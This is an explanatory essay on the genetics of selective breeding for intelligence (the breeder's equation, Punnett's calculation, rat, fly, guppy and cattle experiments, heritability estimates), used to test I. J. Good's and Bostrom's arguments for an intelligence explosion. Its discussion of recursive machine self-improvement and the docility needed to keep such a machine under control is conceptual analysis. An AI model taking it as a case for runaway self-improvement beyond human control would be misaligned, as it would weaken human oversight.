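# Why breeding for human intelligence is slow, and what that shows about machine self-improvement

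## The question and the ideas it needs

Selective breeding means choosing which individuals become parents to shift a heritable trait in their descendants. Farmers have used it for thousands of years on traits such as the milk yield of cattle and the size of maize cobs. In principle it should also work on human intelligence, since people differ in intelligence and part of the difference is genetic. People have also studied intelligence and learned a fair amount about how children inherit it. Yet no human lineage has bred itself to be far more intelligent than the rest of the species.

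That fact bears on an argument about machines. Since the 1960s, some mathematicians, philosophers and AI theorists have held that a machine able to design machines would set off a runaway process, in which each machine builds a more intelligent one and they soon far exceed human intelligence. Humans seem to be a natural test of this idea, because they are intelligent and can work on intelligence, yet they have not set off such a process. Some writers conclude that intelligence is hard to raise in anything, including machines. Others blame the biology of human reproduction, which machines do not share. Still others doubt that better brains were ever the main source of progress, and credit whole societies instead. Which of them is right depends largely on why the human case is slow, and examining that requires a few ideas from psychology and genetics.

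### IQ is a relative scale

An IQ score ranks a person against others who took the same tests. Psychologists test a large sample of people, set the average at 100, and scale the scores so that the standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) is 15 points. Someone who scores 115 has done better than about 84 percent of the sample, and someone who scores 130 has done better than about 98 percent. Unlike length, IQ has no true zero, so a score of 150 does not mean that a person is 50 percent more intelligent than someone who scores 100.

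Test-makers also have to reset the average from time to time. For much of the twentieth century, scores on a fixed test rose by about three points a decade, a trend called the Flynn effect. *SRG 4*, a set of notes from an online reading group on superintelligence, records the rise and adds that it may be ending. So a claim that breeding would "add 15 points" has to mean 15 points on today's norms, which would put the average child of the programme at today's 84th percentile.

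An IQ of 200 is almost seven standard deviations above the mean, and on a normal curve fewer than one person in ten billion would reach it. Nobody can calibrate a test at that level without people who score that high, so an IQ of 200 or 300 in a forecast is an extrapolation. It may still describe how far a genetic model's prediction has moved, but we can no longer use it to tell whom the person would outscore.

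The IQ scale means even less for machines. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI theorist Marcus Hutter (2012) distinguishes numerical intelligence, a measure such as an IQ score, from what people would intuitively regard as real intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, imagines a future AI with an IQ of 6,455. He thinks we would have no idea what it could do, because it might have little more than a bundle of special-purpose algorithms for solving test questions. So we have no common unit for comparing a gain in human IQ with a gain in machine ability.

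### Heritability, and traits with thousands of causes

Narrow-sense heritability is a ratio of variances:

h² = V_A / V_P

V_P is the total variance of a trait in a population. V_A is the part that comes from the additive effects of genes, where each genetic variant adds the same amount whatever other variants the person carries. Genes also act in combination, but each parent passes on a random half of its genes, which breaks up most combinations. Additive effects don't depend on those combinations, so breeders predict how far the next generation's mean will move by multiplying V_A/V_P by the selection differential (the gap between the mean of the chosen parents and the mean of their population).

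*SRG 4* cites a study, from 2014 or earlier, which estimated that common genetic variants explain about half of the variation in adults' fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The share may be smaller in children. The variance of IQ is 15 squared, or 225, so if we round the share to one half, the additive effects of genes account for 112.5 and everything else accounts for the other 112.5.

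Heritability describes differences within a particular population under its present conditions. It doesn't measure what would happen if conditions changed for everyone, so "50 percent heritable" does not mean "50 percent fixed". Suppose a country evened out its schools and its children's diets until half of the non-genetic variance was gone. The total variance would fall to about 169, and heritability would rise to two thirds, though nobody's genes had changed.

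Bostrom notes that iodine deficiency still lowers intelligence for life in many poor inland areas, and that fortified table salt would prevent it for a few cents per person per year. In a village where every child lacks iodine to the same degree, heritability might be high because the remaining differences between children might be largely genetic, yet the whole village would score lower than it would with fortified salt. The Flynn effect shows on a larger scale that the environment can shift a whole population's scores, since scores rose much too fast for genetic change to explain. Conversely, the number of fingers on a hand has low heritability even though genes build the hand, because most of the variation comes from accidents.

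Intelligence is also polygenic, meaning that it depends on a very large number of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. The Slate Star Codex blog post *Myers’ Race Car Versus The General Fitness Factor* (2016) mentions one variant that researchers had linked to cognitive ability. The variant is associated with a difference of about 0.3 IQ points, which the post treats as typical of the small effect of a single gene.

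A toy calculation gives a rough idea of how many such variants there are. Suppose every relevant variant comes in two equally common versions, and each copy of the better version adds 0.3 points. A person has two copies of each gene, so each variant contributes 2 × ½ × ½ × 0.3², or 0.045, to the variance. It takes 2,500 variants to produce a genetic variance of 112.5. The average person in this model carries 2,500 favourable copies out of a possible 5,000, and a person one genetic standard deviation above average (between 10 and 11 points) carries only about 35 more. Real variants differ in frequency and effect, and researchers tend to find those with larger effects first, so the true number is probably higher. Height looks similar. A participant in the *SRG 4* discussion refers to a study in which some 9,500 variants together accounted for only about 29 percent of the variation.

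A breeder has to make thousands of genetic variants slightly more common at once, and then do it again in the next generation, because there is no single "intelligence gene" to select for.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The claim about machines goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who was chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. His argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) has three steps.

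1. Suppose that someone builds an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. The ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines could design better ones in turn. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

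Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century (quoted on organism.earth), which didn't happen. But his argument is conditional, so a wrong guess about when step 1 would come true doesn't weaken steps 2 and 3.

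Step 3 is the weak step, because repeated improvement does not by itself produce an explosion. If the first round of redesign adds 10 units of ability, the next 5, the next 2.5 and so on, every machine is better than its parent, but the total gain never passes 20. The length of a round is also unspecified, and could be an afternoon or a decade. An explosion needs short rounds and gains that stay large from one round to the next, and Good's famous passage establishes neither.

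Hutter uses "intelligence explosion" for rapidly increasing intelligence far beyond the human level, and "intelligence singularity" for infinite intelligence in finite time. By these definitions, intelligence could explode even if it had an upper limit, provided that limit was far enough above the human level.

The argument does not need IQ either. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to a critical review of Bostrom's book, prefers a version by the philosopher David Chalmers that replaces "intelligence" with programming ability. If people can build systems that program better than people do, and those systems can do the same in turn, then programming ability should climb, along with whatever reasoning abilities go with it, unless something gets in the way. This seems like an improvement, since we can test programming skill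 without deciding what intelligence is. But the conclusion now depends heavily on nothing getting in the way. Critics still dispute the argument. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists some who doubt the assumptions about growth, some who point to bottlenecks in computing power, physics or knowledge, and some who question whether self-improvement can sustain itself for long.

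A commenter in the *SRG 4* discussion restated Good's argument with people in place of machines. They defined an ultraintelligent person as one who far surpasses everyone else in every intellectual activity. Improving people is one of these activities, so on this argument an ultraintelligent person could produce even better people, and there would "unquestionably" be an explosion. The commenter then asked whether the argument works. One reply accepted it, with the same caveats as the original. Another objected that even a person far cleverer than the mathematician John von Neumann would not have time to be an expert in every field at once. A third said that an ultraintelligent wasp might outthink all other wasps and still be unable to build a simple computer.

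The human version of the argument has the same logic as Good's but sounds much less convincing. This seems to be mostly because everyone knows how long it takes to produce a person. An ultraintelligent geneticist might well choose parents or design genomes better than anyone alive, but would still have to wait decades for the children to grow up and join the research.

Good's conditional claim starts from a being that far surpasses every human in intelligence. No such being has ever existed, so the absence of an intelligence explosion among humans does not refute his claim. At most, it counts against the broader idea that any creature clever enough to work on its own intelligence will soon set off such an explosion.

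### Bostrom's equation, and his paragraph on breeding

Bostrom put Good's idea into a form that people could argue about term by term:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how little the system's intelligence increases for a given amount of effort. Intelligence grows faster when optimization power is higher and recalcitrance is lower. The explosive case is recursive self-improvement, in which each gain in ability increases the system's capacity to make the next. Part of the optimization power then comes from the system itself and grows as the system becomes more capable.

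Bostrom gives no units for any of the terms, and he calls the expression "merely qualitative" until someone says how to quantify them. *Superintelligence 6*, the same reading group's notes on the chapter, calls the equation true by definition. That is fair, since anyone who knew the effort and the resulting growth could calculate the recalcitrance, as Bostrom remarks. The equation can't be used to forecast anything until someone adds a claim about how recalcitrance behaves as the system improves.

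How much hangs on that claim is clear from a short calculation in Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critique of the book. Write I for intelligence, and let optimization power be aI + b, where aI is the system's work on itself and b is outside help. If recalcitrance is a constant k, then

dI/dt = (aI + b) / k

and intelligence grows exponentially. Now let recalcitrance rise with intelligence as well, as cI + d:

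dI/dt = (aI + b) / (cI + d)

As I becomes large, the rate approaches the constant a/c, and growth becomes linear. To compare this with exponential growth, we can leave out the outside help and the constant d, and start both systems at 1 with a gain of 0.1 in the first year. After fifty years, the exponential system, which grows 10 percent every year, reaches about 117, while the linear one reaches 6, even though both improve themselves the whole time.

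Benthall goes too far in saying that Bostrom does not mention rising recalcitrance. Bostrom writes that people often make the easiest improvements first, so later ones are harder, and also that some improvements make others easier. But Benthall is right that the conclusion depends on which effect is stronger, and the equation does not determine that. Bostrom's defenders do not really claim otherwise. MIRI stresses that he offers his worked equations "for illustration only".

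Bostrom gives selective breeding one short paragraph in a chapter on possible paths to superintelligence, before turning to faster methods. He accepts that breeding could in principle raise human intelligence without any technology. But he says a large programme would meet "major political and moral hurdles" and, unless the selection were extremely strong, would need many generations to produce substantial results. He expects that long before then, biotechnology would allow much more direct control of human genetics and make the programme pointless. He does not say in this paragraph that breeding would fail, and he draws no lesson from it about machines. He mentions breeding again only in passing, when he compares the recalcitrance of different routes.

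### Failing, and working slowly

People easily confuse the claim that breeding cannot make people much more intelligent with the claim that it could, but would take centuries, because both fit the observation that nobody has bred much more intelligent people. That could also be simply because no one has kept a breeding programme going for a dozen generations.

Progress per generation is different from progress per year. Gain per year is gain per generation divided by the generation interval, the average age of parents when their children are born. Suppose, for illustration, that a programme gained 5 IQ points every generation. After twelve generations it would have gained 60 points, an enormous change, but at thirty years a generation this would take 360 years. An animal with a generation of three months, making the same relative progress per generation, would take three years. Selection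 would be equally effective per generation in both cases, and the human programme would be slower only because human generations are longer.

People who have estimated the effects of selection on human intelligence tend to think that it would work and that the gains would accumulate. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) analyse the choice of embryos in fertility treatment and judge that the effects would be much greater over several generations than over one.

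The two claims have different implications for machines. If strong selection produced hardly any gain in each generation, there would be some reason to suspect that intelligence itself resists improvement, and the suspicion might carry over to software. If selection works in each generation but is slow because children take years to grow up, the human case is mostly evidence about how long humans take to mature. We would still need to know how long a round of improvement takes for a machine, and whether the gains hold up from one round to the next. Bostrom's equation doesn't separate the two cases because it measures growth per unit of time, so a small gain in each generation and a long wait between generations both appear as high recalcitrance.

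## How fast breeding could raise intelligence

Animal breeders use a simple formula to predict roughly how much one round of selection will change a trait. For IQ, the formula gives a gain of between almost zero and 13 points per generation, depending mainly on how many people the programme prevents from becoming parents.

### The breeder's equation

Let P be the number of IQ points by which a person's score differs from the population mean. We can split it into two parts, P = A + E, where A is the sum of the additive effects of the person's genes and E is everything else, from schooling to luck on the day of the test. Someone who scores 130 has P = 30. Some of the 30 is probably A and some is probably E, because people with very high scores tend to have been fortunate in both. If A and E vary independently, the best guess divides P in proportion to their variances:

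expected A = (V_A / V_P) × P = h²P

If heritability is one half, then for people who score 130, on average 15 of their 30 points above the mean come from additive genetic effects and 15 from everything else.

Only A passes to the children, and a child's expected A is the average of its parents' A. The child's E starts afresh, and will average zero if the children grow up in ordinary circumstances. So if the chosen parents score on average S points above the population mean, their children will on average score R points above it, where

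R = h² × S

Geneticists call this the breeder's equation, where S is the selection differential and R is the response to selection. Parents who both score 130 would have children who average 115, which is regression to the mean. This regression happens only once. If children from different couples marry each other, their own children should also average about 115, because the 15 points lost were not genetic.

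S depends on how choosy the breeder is and on how widely the trait varies, so breeders usually write it as S = iσ. Here σ is the standard deviation of the trait, and i, the selection intensity, is the number of standard deviations by which the chosen parents exceed the mean. If the breeder takes everyone above a cutoff and the scores follow a normal curve, i depends only on the fraction taken. (It is the height of the standard normal curve at the cutoff divided by that fraction.) Dividing by L, the generation interval in years, gives the gain per year:

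R / L = i × h² × σ / L

A breeder can often change i and L, but has much less control over h² and σ. The examples below use σ = 15 and L = 28 years, and assume h² = 0.5, though estimates of the heritability of intelligence vary.

### Four programmes

Suppose first that only the top 10 percent of scorers become parents. The cutoff is about 119, and the people above it average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, or 126. S is then 1.755 × 15 = 26.3 points, and R is half of that, about 13 points. This is so fast that if the second generation gained as much as the first, the average grandchild would score as high as only the top 4 percent do today.

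But the population also has to replace itself. The top tenth of 1,000 people make up 50 couples, and each couple would have to raise 20 children to produce the next 1,000 people. Hardly any women could bear that many. Those who came close would be having children into their forties, which would increase L and cancel some of the yearly gain.

| Who has the children | Intensity (i) | Gain per generation | Gain per year | Children per couple |
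| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 10 percent only | 1.755 | 13.2 points | 0.47 | 20 |
| Top half only | 0.80 | 6.0 points | 0.21 | 4 |
| Everyone, with slightly larger families in the upper half | 0.08 | 0.6 points | 0.02 | 2.2 and 1.8 |
| Fathers from the top 1 percent, mothers unselected | 1.33 | 10.0 points | 0.36 | 2 |

If only the top half reproduces, each couple needs just four children, an ordinary family size in many countries a few generations ago. Intelligence still rises by about 6 points a generation, but half the population has no children.

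The third programme is the only one in the table that resembles a normal government policy. It forbids nothing, but some incentive leads couples in the upper half of the distribution to have 2.2 children on average and couples in the lower half to have 1.8. Parents in the upper half average 12 points above the mean and raise 55 percent of the children, while those in the lower half average 12 points below it and raise 45 percent. The selection differential is 0.55 × 12 − 0.45 × 12, or 1.2 points, so the response is 0.6 points a generation, or about 0.02 a year. A gain of 15 points would take 25 generations, or 700 years. The Flynn effect raised scores about fourteen times as fast, by about 0.3 points a year, so a policy like this could run for decades with no visible effect on test results.

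The fourth programme relies on men being able to have far more children than women can. The top 1 percent of men average 2.665 standard deviations above the mean, a score of 140. If they father all the children and the mothers are a cross-section of women, the parents average 20 points above the mean and their children average 10 points above it. Families still have two children, but each donor fathers about 200, and 99 of every 100 men raise children who are not genetically theirs. A few people have set up sperm banks with this aim, though on a tiny scale.

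All these gains are proportional to h². If the true value were 0.3, the top-10-percent programme would gain 7.9 points a generation instead of 13.2, or 0.28 points a year. Milder selection makes a larger difference, reducing the gain by a factor of 22 between the first programme and the third. The equation forecasts only one generation at a time. Selection gradually changes the genetic variation it works on, so later gains may not equal the first.

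### Punnett's 90 generations

A well-known calculation from a century ago made selective breeding look much slower than this. Many geneticists of the 1910s accepted the American psychologist Henry Goddard's claim that a single recessive gene caused "feeble-mindedness", the term then used for intellectual disability. A recessive gene affects only people who carry two copies of it. In *Eliminating Feeblemindedness* (1917), the Cambridge geneticist R. C. Punnett calculated how long it would take to get rid of such a trait if no affected person had children.

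Let q be the frequency of the harmful version and p = 1 − q the frequency of the normal one. If people mate at random, a fraction q² have two harmful copies and are affected, 2pq are healthy carriers with one copy, and p² have none. Once the affected people stop having children, the parents of the next generation are the remaining p² + 2pq, and the frequency of the harmful version among them is

q(1) = pq / (p² + 2pq) = q / (1 + q)

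Taking reciprocals gives 1/q(1) = 1/q + 1. So each generation adds exactly 1 to 1/q, and after n generations

q(n) = q / (1 + nq)

At an incidence of 1 in 100, q² is 0.01, so q is 0.1 and 1/q is 10. At an incidence of 1 in 10,000, 1/q is 100. Reducing the incidence from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 therefore takes 90 generations, or about 2,500 years.

It takes so long because the programme stops only affected people from reproducing, and most of the harmful copies are in healthy carriers. When 1 person in 100 is affected, another 18 are carriers, and only a tenth of the harmful copies are in affected people. When the incidence has fallen to 1 in 10,000, that share is a hundredth.

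The statistician Ronald Fisher, who supported eugenics, replied in *The Elimination of Mental Defect* (1924). He did not dispute the algebra, but he objected that the figure of 90 generations drew attention to the last and slowest stretch, when most of the benefit comes early. By Punnett's own formula, the first generation cuts the number of cases by 17 percent, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 121, and ten generations cut it by three quarters. Fisher also objected to the assumption of random mating. If affected people and carriers tend to marry within the same families and neighbourhoods, more children inherit two harmful copies, and selection removes those copies faster.

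Fisher was right on both points, but the larger problem was the assumption of a single recessive gene. Punnett's formula does apply to some severe recessive conditions, such as phenylketonuria, which damages the brain if untreated. Ordinary differences in intelligence, however, involve variants in many genes, and one copy of a variant has about half the effect of two, so there is no large pool of copies hidden from selection.

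Under the many-gene model, excluding a small group at the bottom does very little. Stopping only the bottom 1 percent from having children would raise the parents' average by 0.4 points and the children's by 0.2. The share of people below the old cutoff would fall by about 5 percent, less than the 17 percent that Punnett's formula gives for the first generation, so Punnett was not simply too pessimistic. Letting only the top half reproduce would raise the children's average by 6 points, and if the spread of scores stayed the same, the share of people who score below 70 would fall from 2.3 percent to 0.8 percent in one generation. An effective programme would therefore have to select across the whole distribution, which makes it much more intrusive than the early eugenicists' talk of a small "defective" class suggested.

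### Breeding animals to learn

Nobody has tested any of this on people, but several laboratories have bred animals for learning. According to *Tolman and Tryon* (Innis, 1992), the psychologist Edward Tolman published the first such study, and his student Robert Tryon then ran the first major long-term one. Tryon began with 142 rats and ran each of them nineteen times through a maze with seventeen blind alleys. He counted each entry into a blind alley as an error, bred the rats with the fewest errors together and those with the most together, and repeated this with their offspring. A textbook figure based on his data, Macmillan's *Selective breeding for “maze brightness” and “maze dullness” in rats*, shows a growing share of the "bright" strain making few errors and a growing share of the "dull" strain making many. By about the seventh generation the two strains hardly overlapped, and further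 selection added little to the difference.

Such results could reflect what the experimenters expected to see. *Tryon's Rat Experiment*, an annotated bibliography on Gwern.net, describes a 1963 test of this by Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode. They gave undergraduates randomly chosen rats, telling some students that their rats were maze-bright and others that theirs were maze-dull. The students' results differed in the expected direction, but the differences were small and barely reached statistical significance. Tryon's strains differed by much more, and his apparatus moved the rats and recorded their errors automatically, so expectation probably explains little of his result.

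The levelling-off after seven generations is harder to interpret. The strains may have run out of useful genetic variation, or the maze may have stopped measuring it. Heron (1941) met the second problem at around the fifteenth generation of a separate selection experiment with a different maze. His maze had twelve choices, so a rat that guessed would make six errors per run on average, and his dull rats never did better than that. Differences between their scores were mostly noise, so choosing the worst of them as parents achieved nothing. Among the bright rats, a longer test of 32 runs let him choose parents better, and their offspring made markedly fewer errors. A human programme would eventually have the same difficulty, because existing IQ tests can't reliably rank people far above the current range.

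Fruit flies allow a much longer experiment. In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, Mery and Kawecki (2002) bred flies for 51 generations under conditions that rewarded learning. Mery (2003) describes the full design in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*. The flies descended from 2,000 caught in Basel. In each generation, 150 adults from each of eight selected populations had three hours to lay eggs on either an orange jelly or a pineapple jelly, one of which contained quinine, a bitter substance that flies avoid. The flies then had two more three-hour periods with fresh jellies that contained no quinine. Mery bred the next generation from 250 eggs laid in the last period on the fruit that had not been bitter in the first. A fly that still remembered which fruit to avoid therefore left more offspring. He switched the bitter fruit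 every generation so that an inborn taste for orange would not help, and he kept eight control populations that never met quinine.

At the start, the bitter jelly had no detectable effect on where the flies laid their eggs a few hours later. From about the fifteenth generation, the selected populations consistently avoided the fruit that had been bitter, and the controls never did. Most of the change came within 20 generations, or about nine months at 14 days per generation. Twenty human generations would take 560 years.

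Progress then slowed, and Mery thinks the populations had probably lost genetic variation. An insecticide accident at generation 27 had wiped out one selected and one control population and reduced another to about 20 adults. He suspended selection for five generations to let the populations recover, and some of the gain disappeared meanwhile. With only 150 parents per generation, a population loses some variants by chance even without accidents. The experiment therefore does not show where a large population would have stopped improving.

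Parasitic wasps responded faster still. *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection* reports on an experiment in which female wasps laid eggs in hosts on a yellow or blue background and, a day later, chose between the yellow and blue ends of a tube. Only females that chose the colour they had been trained on became parents. All four selected lines had improved significantly within ten generations, while four lines with randomly chosen parents had not.

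Some attempts fail. In *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, a review of the fly research, Kawecki mentions one in which flies did not respond to selection for avoiding an odour they had experienced together with violent shaking. *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory* reports a more recent attempt, in which selecting flies for learning and memory in a small maze with odours improved neither. Animals seem to respond to selection on many learning tasks, but not on all of them. We can't learn from these experiments whether the human figure would be 13 points a generation or 8, since that depends on the heritability of IQ in people, but they do support the general prediction that small gains accumulate over successive generations.

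### What the selected animals were better at

A breeder gets whatever raises the score on the chosen test, which may not be the trait the breeder wanted. In 1949 the psychologist L. V. Searle gave rats from Tryon's bright and dull strains about thirty different measures, including several kinds of maze and tests of fearfulness. On some tasks the dull rats did as well as the bright ones or better. The bright rats were more strongly driven by food, which was the reward in Tryon's maze, and less bothered by the maze's mechanical parts. The dull rats were frightened of the apparatus but did well when the task was to escape from water. Searle found no evidence that the strains differed in general learning ability. Tryon had apparently bred, at least in part, for rats that were motivated by food and calm in his maze.

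The failed maze experiment on flies is similar, because selection changed how the flies climbed but not their learning or memory. Wahlsten (1972) reviewed genetic experiments on animal learning and complained that researchers' understanding of genetics had advanced more than their understanding of learning, and that they had often selected on whatever measure was convenient.

The improvement in Mery and Kawecki's flies seems more general than that in Tryon's rats. The flies also learned to avoid the bitter fruit when choosing between apple and tomato, which their ancestors had never encountered in the experiment. Kawecki reports that in later tests the selected flies were better at learning to avoid an odour paired with shaking, a task with a different stimulus, a different punishment and no egg-laying. (Direct selection on this kind of task had failed.) The flies had not simply become keener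 on one fruit or more sensitive to quinine, so selection seems to have improved a fairly general ability to learn from bad experiences.

The selected flies learned faster and remembered longer than the controls, but there was no sign that they could learn anything an ordinary fly couldn't learn with more practice. They changed their behaviour after 45 minutes of training, while the controls needed between 135 and 225 minutes. They still remembered after three hours, whereas Mery could detect no memory in the controls after two. But after 315 minutes of training, both groups avoided the bitter fruit equally strongly.

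A human breeding programme that selected people by their scores on a full IQ test would be less prone to Tryon's problem, because an IQ score combines many kinds of task and a quirk that helps with only one of them adds little to the total. The programme would still favour any trait that helps on all the tasks, which might include patience or a willingness to try hard on tests.

The gain also depends on how the animals grow up. R. M. Cooper and John Zubek showed this in 1958 with bright and dull rats bred at McGill University (people often confuse these with Tryon's rats). They raised some of each strain in bare cages and others in cages with ramps, tunnels, mirrors and other objects, then counted their errors on a series of maze problems. They compared these scores with those of rats from the same strains raised in ordinary laboratory cages.

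| Rearing | Errors, bright strain | Errors, dull strain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare cage | 170 | 170 |
| Ordinary cage | 117 | 164 |
| Enriched cage | 111 | 120 |

Thirteen generations of selection had produced a gap of 47 errors between the bright and dull strains of rats in ordinary cages, like those the breeders had used. In bare cages the gap vanished. In enriched cages it shrank to 9, perhaps partly because the problems were too easy to separate good rats from very good ones. Enriched cages improved the dull strain's performance almost as much as all the breeding had improved the bright strain's. The breeder's equation assumes that the next generation grows up in conditions like those in which heritability was measured. If a programme raised the average genetic score by 13 points while schools or nutrition deteriorated, the children might not score higher.

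### What the gains cost

The likely reason wild flies haven't already evolved better learning, even though it seems useful and flies can evolve it within a year, is that it harms them in some other way. In *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, Mery and Kawecki (2003) put larvae from their selected and control populations into vials with very little food and an equal number of white-eyed competitors. Kawecki reports that flies from the control populations made up about 80 percent of the survivors in their vials, while flies from the selected populations made up about 55 percent in theirs. Crosses between the selected populations did no better, so inbreeding did not cause the difference.

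The selected flies also aged faster. Females lived 15 percent less long than the controls, and males 10 percent. *Learning Ability and Longevity* (Burger, Kolss and colleagues, 2008) found the reverse trade-off too, with flies bred for long life showing an almost 40 percent reduction in learning ability when young. Flies bred to survive on poor food also learned worse. Since the same pattern appears whichever of these traits researchers select, it is probably not an accident of one experiment, and some variants that help a fly learn seem to harm it in other ways.

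Selection had similar drawbacks in guppies, which researchers bred for the brain itself. In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) selected for brains that were large or small for the fish's body length. A guppy's brain can't be weighed while the fish is alive, so the researchers let each pair breed, then killed the parents and weighed their brains. They started with 75 pairs in each of three replicates and, according to *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies*, founded the large-brained and small-brained lines with offspring of the top and bottom quarter for relative brain size. After two generations, the lines differed in relative brain size by 9 percent. *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size* reports a difference of 13.6 percent by the fourth generation.

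Large-brained females did better than small-brained ones at learning which number of symbols marked the way to food. Males showed no such difference in that test, but in *A larger brain confers a benefit* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014), large-brained males learned the route through a maze faster when the reward was a female. However, the large-brained fish had smaller guts (by about 20 percent in males and 8 percent in females) and produced 19 percent fewer offspring in their first brood. Kotrschal (2015) later found that large-brained females also grew more slowly in their first ten weeks, and that their guts did not compensate for their smaller size by digesting food more efficiently.

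Researchers still dispute how much cleverer the fish became. The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe challenged the inference from larger brains to better learning, and the original team defended it in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013). A later experiment gives the critics some support. By the fifth generation, the lines differed by 15.4 percent in relative brain size and 11.9 percent in the number of neurons. Yet *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports that when fish from the seventh generation had to repeatedly relearn which of two options led to food, brain size did not predict the strategies they used. The larger brains seem to have helped with some tasks.

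These drawbacks may not apply to people. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, the anthropologist Leslie Aiello, who helped to develop the idea that large brains evolved in exchange for smaller guts, said she was "a bit concerned with extending the conclusion beyond guppies" and wanted to see the work repeated in mammals such as mice. Some drawbacks may also matter only in harsh conditions. Kawecki found no difference between selected and control flies in body size, development time or early fertility when food was plentiful, but the selected larvae fell behind when they had to compete for it. A well-fed human population might avoid that kind of drawback but still age faster, as the flies did even without a food shortage, and faster ageing in people would take decades to notice.

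### Dairy cattle and the shorter generation

All of these experiments went faster because they used animals that breed young. Dairy breeders have shortened the generations of cattle, which are large and normally breed slowly.

Bulls give no milk, so a breeder can't judge a bull's value for milk production by looking at him. For decades breeders relied on the progeny test instead. Farmers used semen from a young bull to inseminate cows in many herds, waited for his daughters to grow up and calve, and then measured their milk. The results were accurate, and artificial insemination let the best bulls father thousands of calves, much as in the sperm-donor programme above. But a bull was often six or seven years old before breeders knew whether to use him as the father of the next generation of bulls.

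Genomic selection removes most of the wait. Researchers record the milk yields and the DNA of a large number of animals, and estimate the effect of tens of thousands of genetic markers at once. They can then predict the value of a newborn calf from a DNA sample. To see why this helps, we can write the yearly gain in a slightly more general form:

gain per year = i × r × σ_A / L

Here σ_A is the standard deviation of the additive genetic effects, and r is the breeder's accuracy, the correlation between an animal's estimated and true genetic value. When breeders judge each animal by its own performance, r equals the square root of h², and the formula reduces to the earlier one. Suppose that a progeny test has an accuracy of 0.9 and a generation of 7 years, and that a DNA test has an accuracy of 0.7 and a generation of 2.5 years. Switching to the DNA test raises r/L from 0.13 to 0.28, so the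 yearly gain more than doubles despite the lower accuracy.

American breeders began using official genomic predictions for Holstein cattle in 2009. In *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals in US Holstein dairy cattle*, García-Ruiz and colleagues (2016) found that the average age of the fathers of bulls then fell from about 7 years to less than 2.5, and that of the mothers of bulls from about 4 to about 2.5. Yearly genetic gains in milk, fat and protein yield rose by 50 to 100 percent. Yearly gains in traits with low heritability, such as fertility and length of productive life, tripled or quadrupled, because an animal's own record had been a poor guide to its genes for these traits.

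The cattle did not mature faster. A young bull can produce semen at about a year old, and a heifer can conceive at about fifteen months. Breeders had therefore spent most of the seven years waiting for information, and a DNA test could eliminate that wait. Human parents are 28 on average mainly for other reasons. A DNA test could rank a newborn baby just as early as a newborn calf, but the baby would still need well over a decade to reach puberty, and most people would want to wait much longer than that before having children.

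## Genetic limits on selecting for intelligence

The breeder's equation predicts a gain of about 13 IQ points a generation if only the top tenth of scorers become parents and heritability is 0.5. Estimates of the heritability of intelligence differ by a factor of about two depending on the method, so the predicted gain is uncertain by about the same factor.

### Why estimates of heritability differ

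The oldest method compares twins. Identical twins share all their DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the variants that differ between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, the extra resemblance between identical twins must come from the other half of the DNA. Doubling it gives the heritability:

h² = 2 × (r_identical − r_fraternal)

Correlations of 0.80 for identical twins and 0.55 for fraternal twins, for example, would give a heritability of 0.5. Tucker-Drob, Briley and Harden (2013) quote a remark from 1997 that the debate had narrowed to whether IQ is 50 or 70 percent heritable. Estimates also depend on the test. *Brain asymmetry and its association with inattention and heritability during neurodevelopment* used 304 identical and 424 fraternal pairs of children, and put heritability at 34 percent for fluid ability, 61 percent for crystallised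 ability (learned knowledge such as vocabulary) and 52 percent for the two combined. However, if parents and teachers treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones, the formula counts the effect of that treatment as genetic.

Another method compares people who are not close relatives, checking whether pairs with slightly more similar DNA also have more similar IQ scores. *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development* applied this method to common variants in 6,495 British children, with some missing IQ scores filled in statistically. It estimated heritability at 0.46 at age 4 and 0.56 at age 16, but the rise was not statistically significant.

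Common variants are only part of the genome. In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed the whole genomes of 347,630 people of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. Using 40 million variants, some with a frequency as low as 1 in 10,000, they estimated the heritability of fluid intelligence at 0.328. A comparison of relatives in the same database gave 0.405, but the difference could be due to chance.

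Both figures are well below the usual twin estimates, and the test may be part of the reason. The UK Biobank's fluid intelligence test has thirteen questions and lasts two minutes, so luck affects scores more than it would on a full IQ test. Luck adds to the total variance V_P but not to the genetic variance V_A, which lowers h². If a third of the variance in these scores were due to luck, the heritability of the underlying ability would be 0.328 divided by two thirds, or 0.49.

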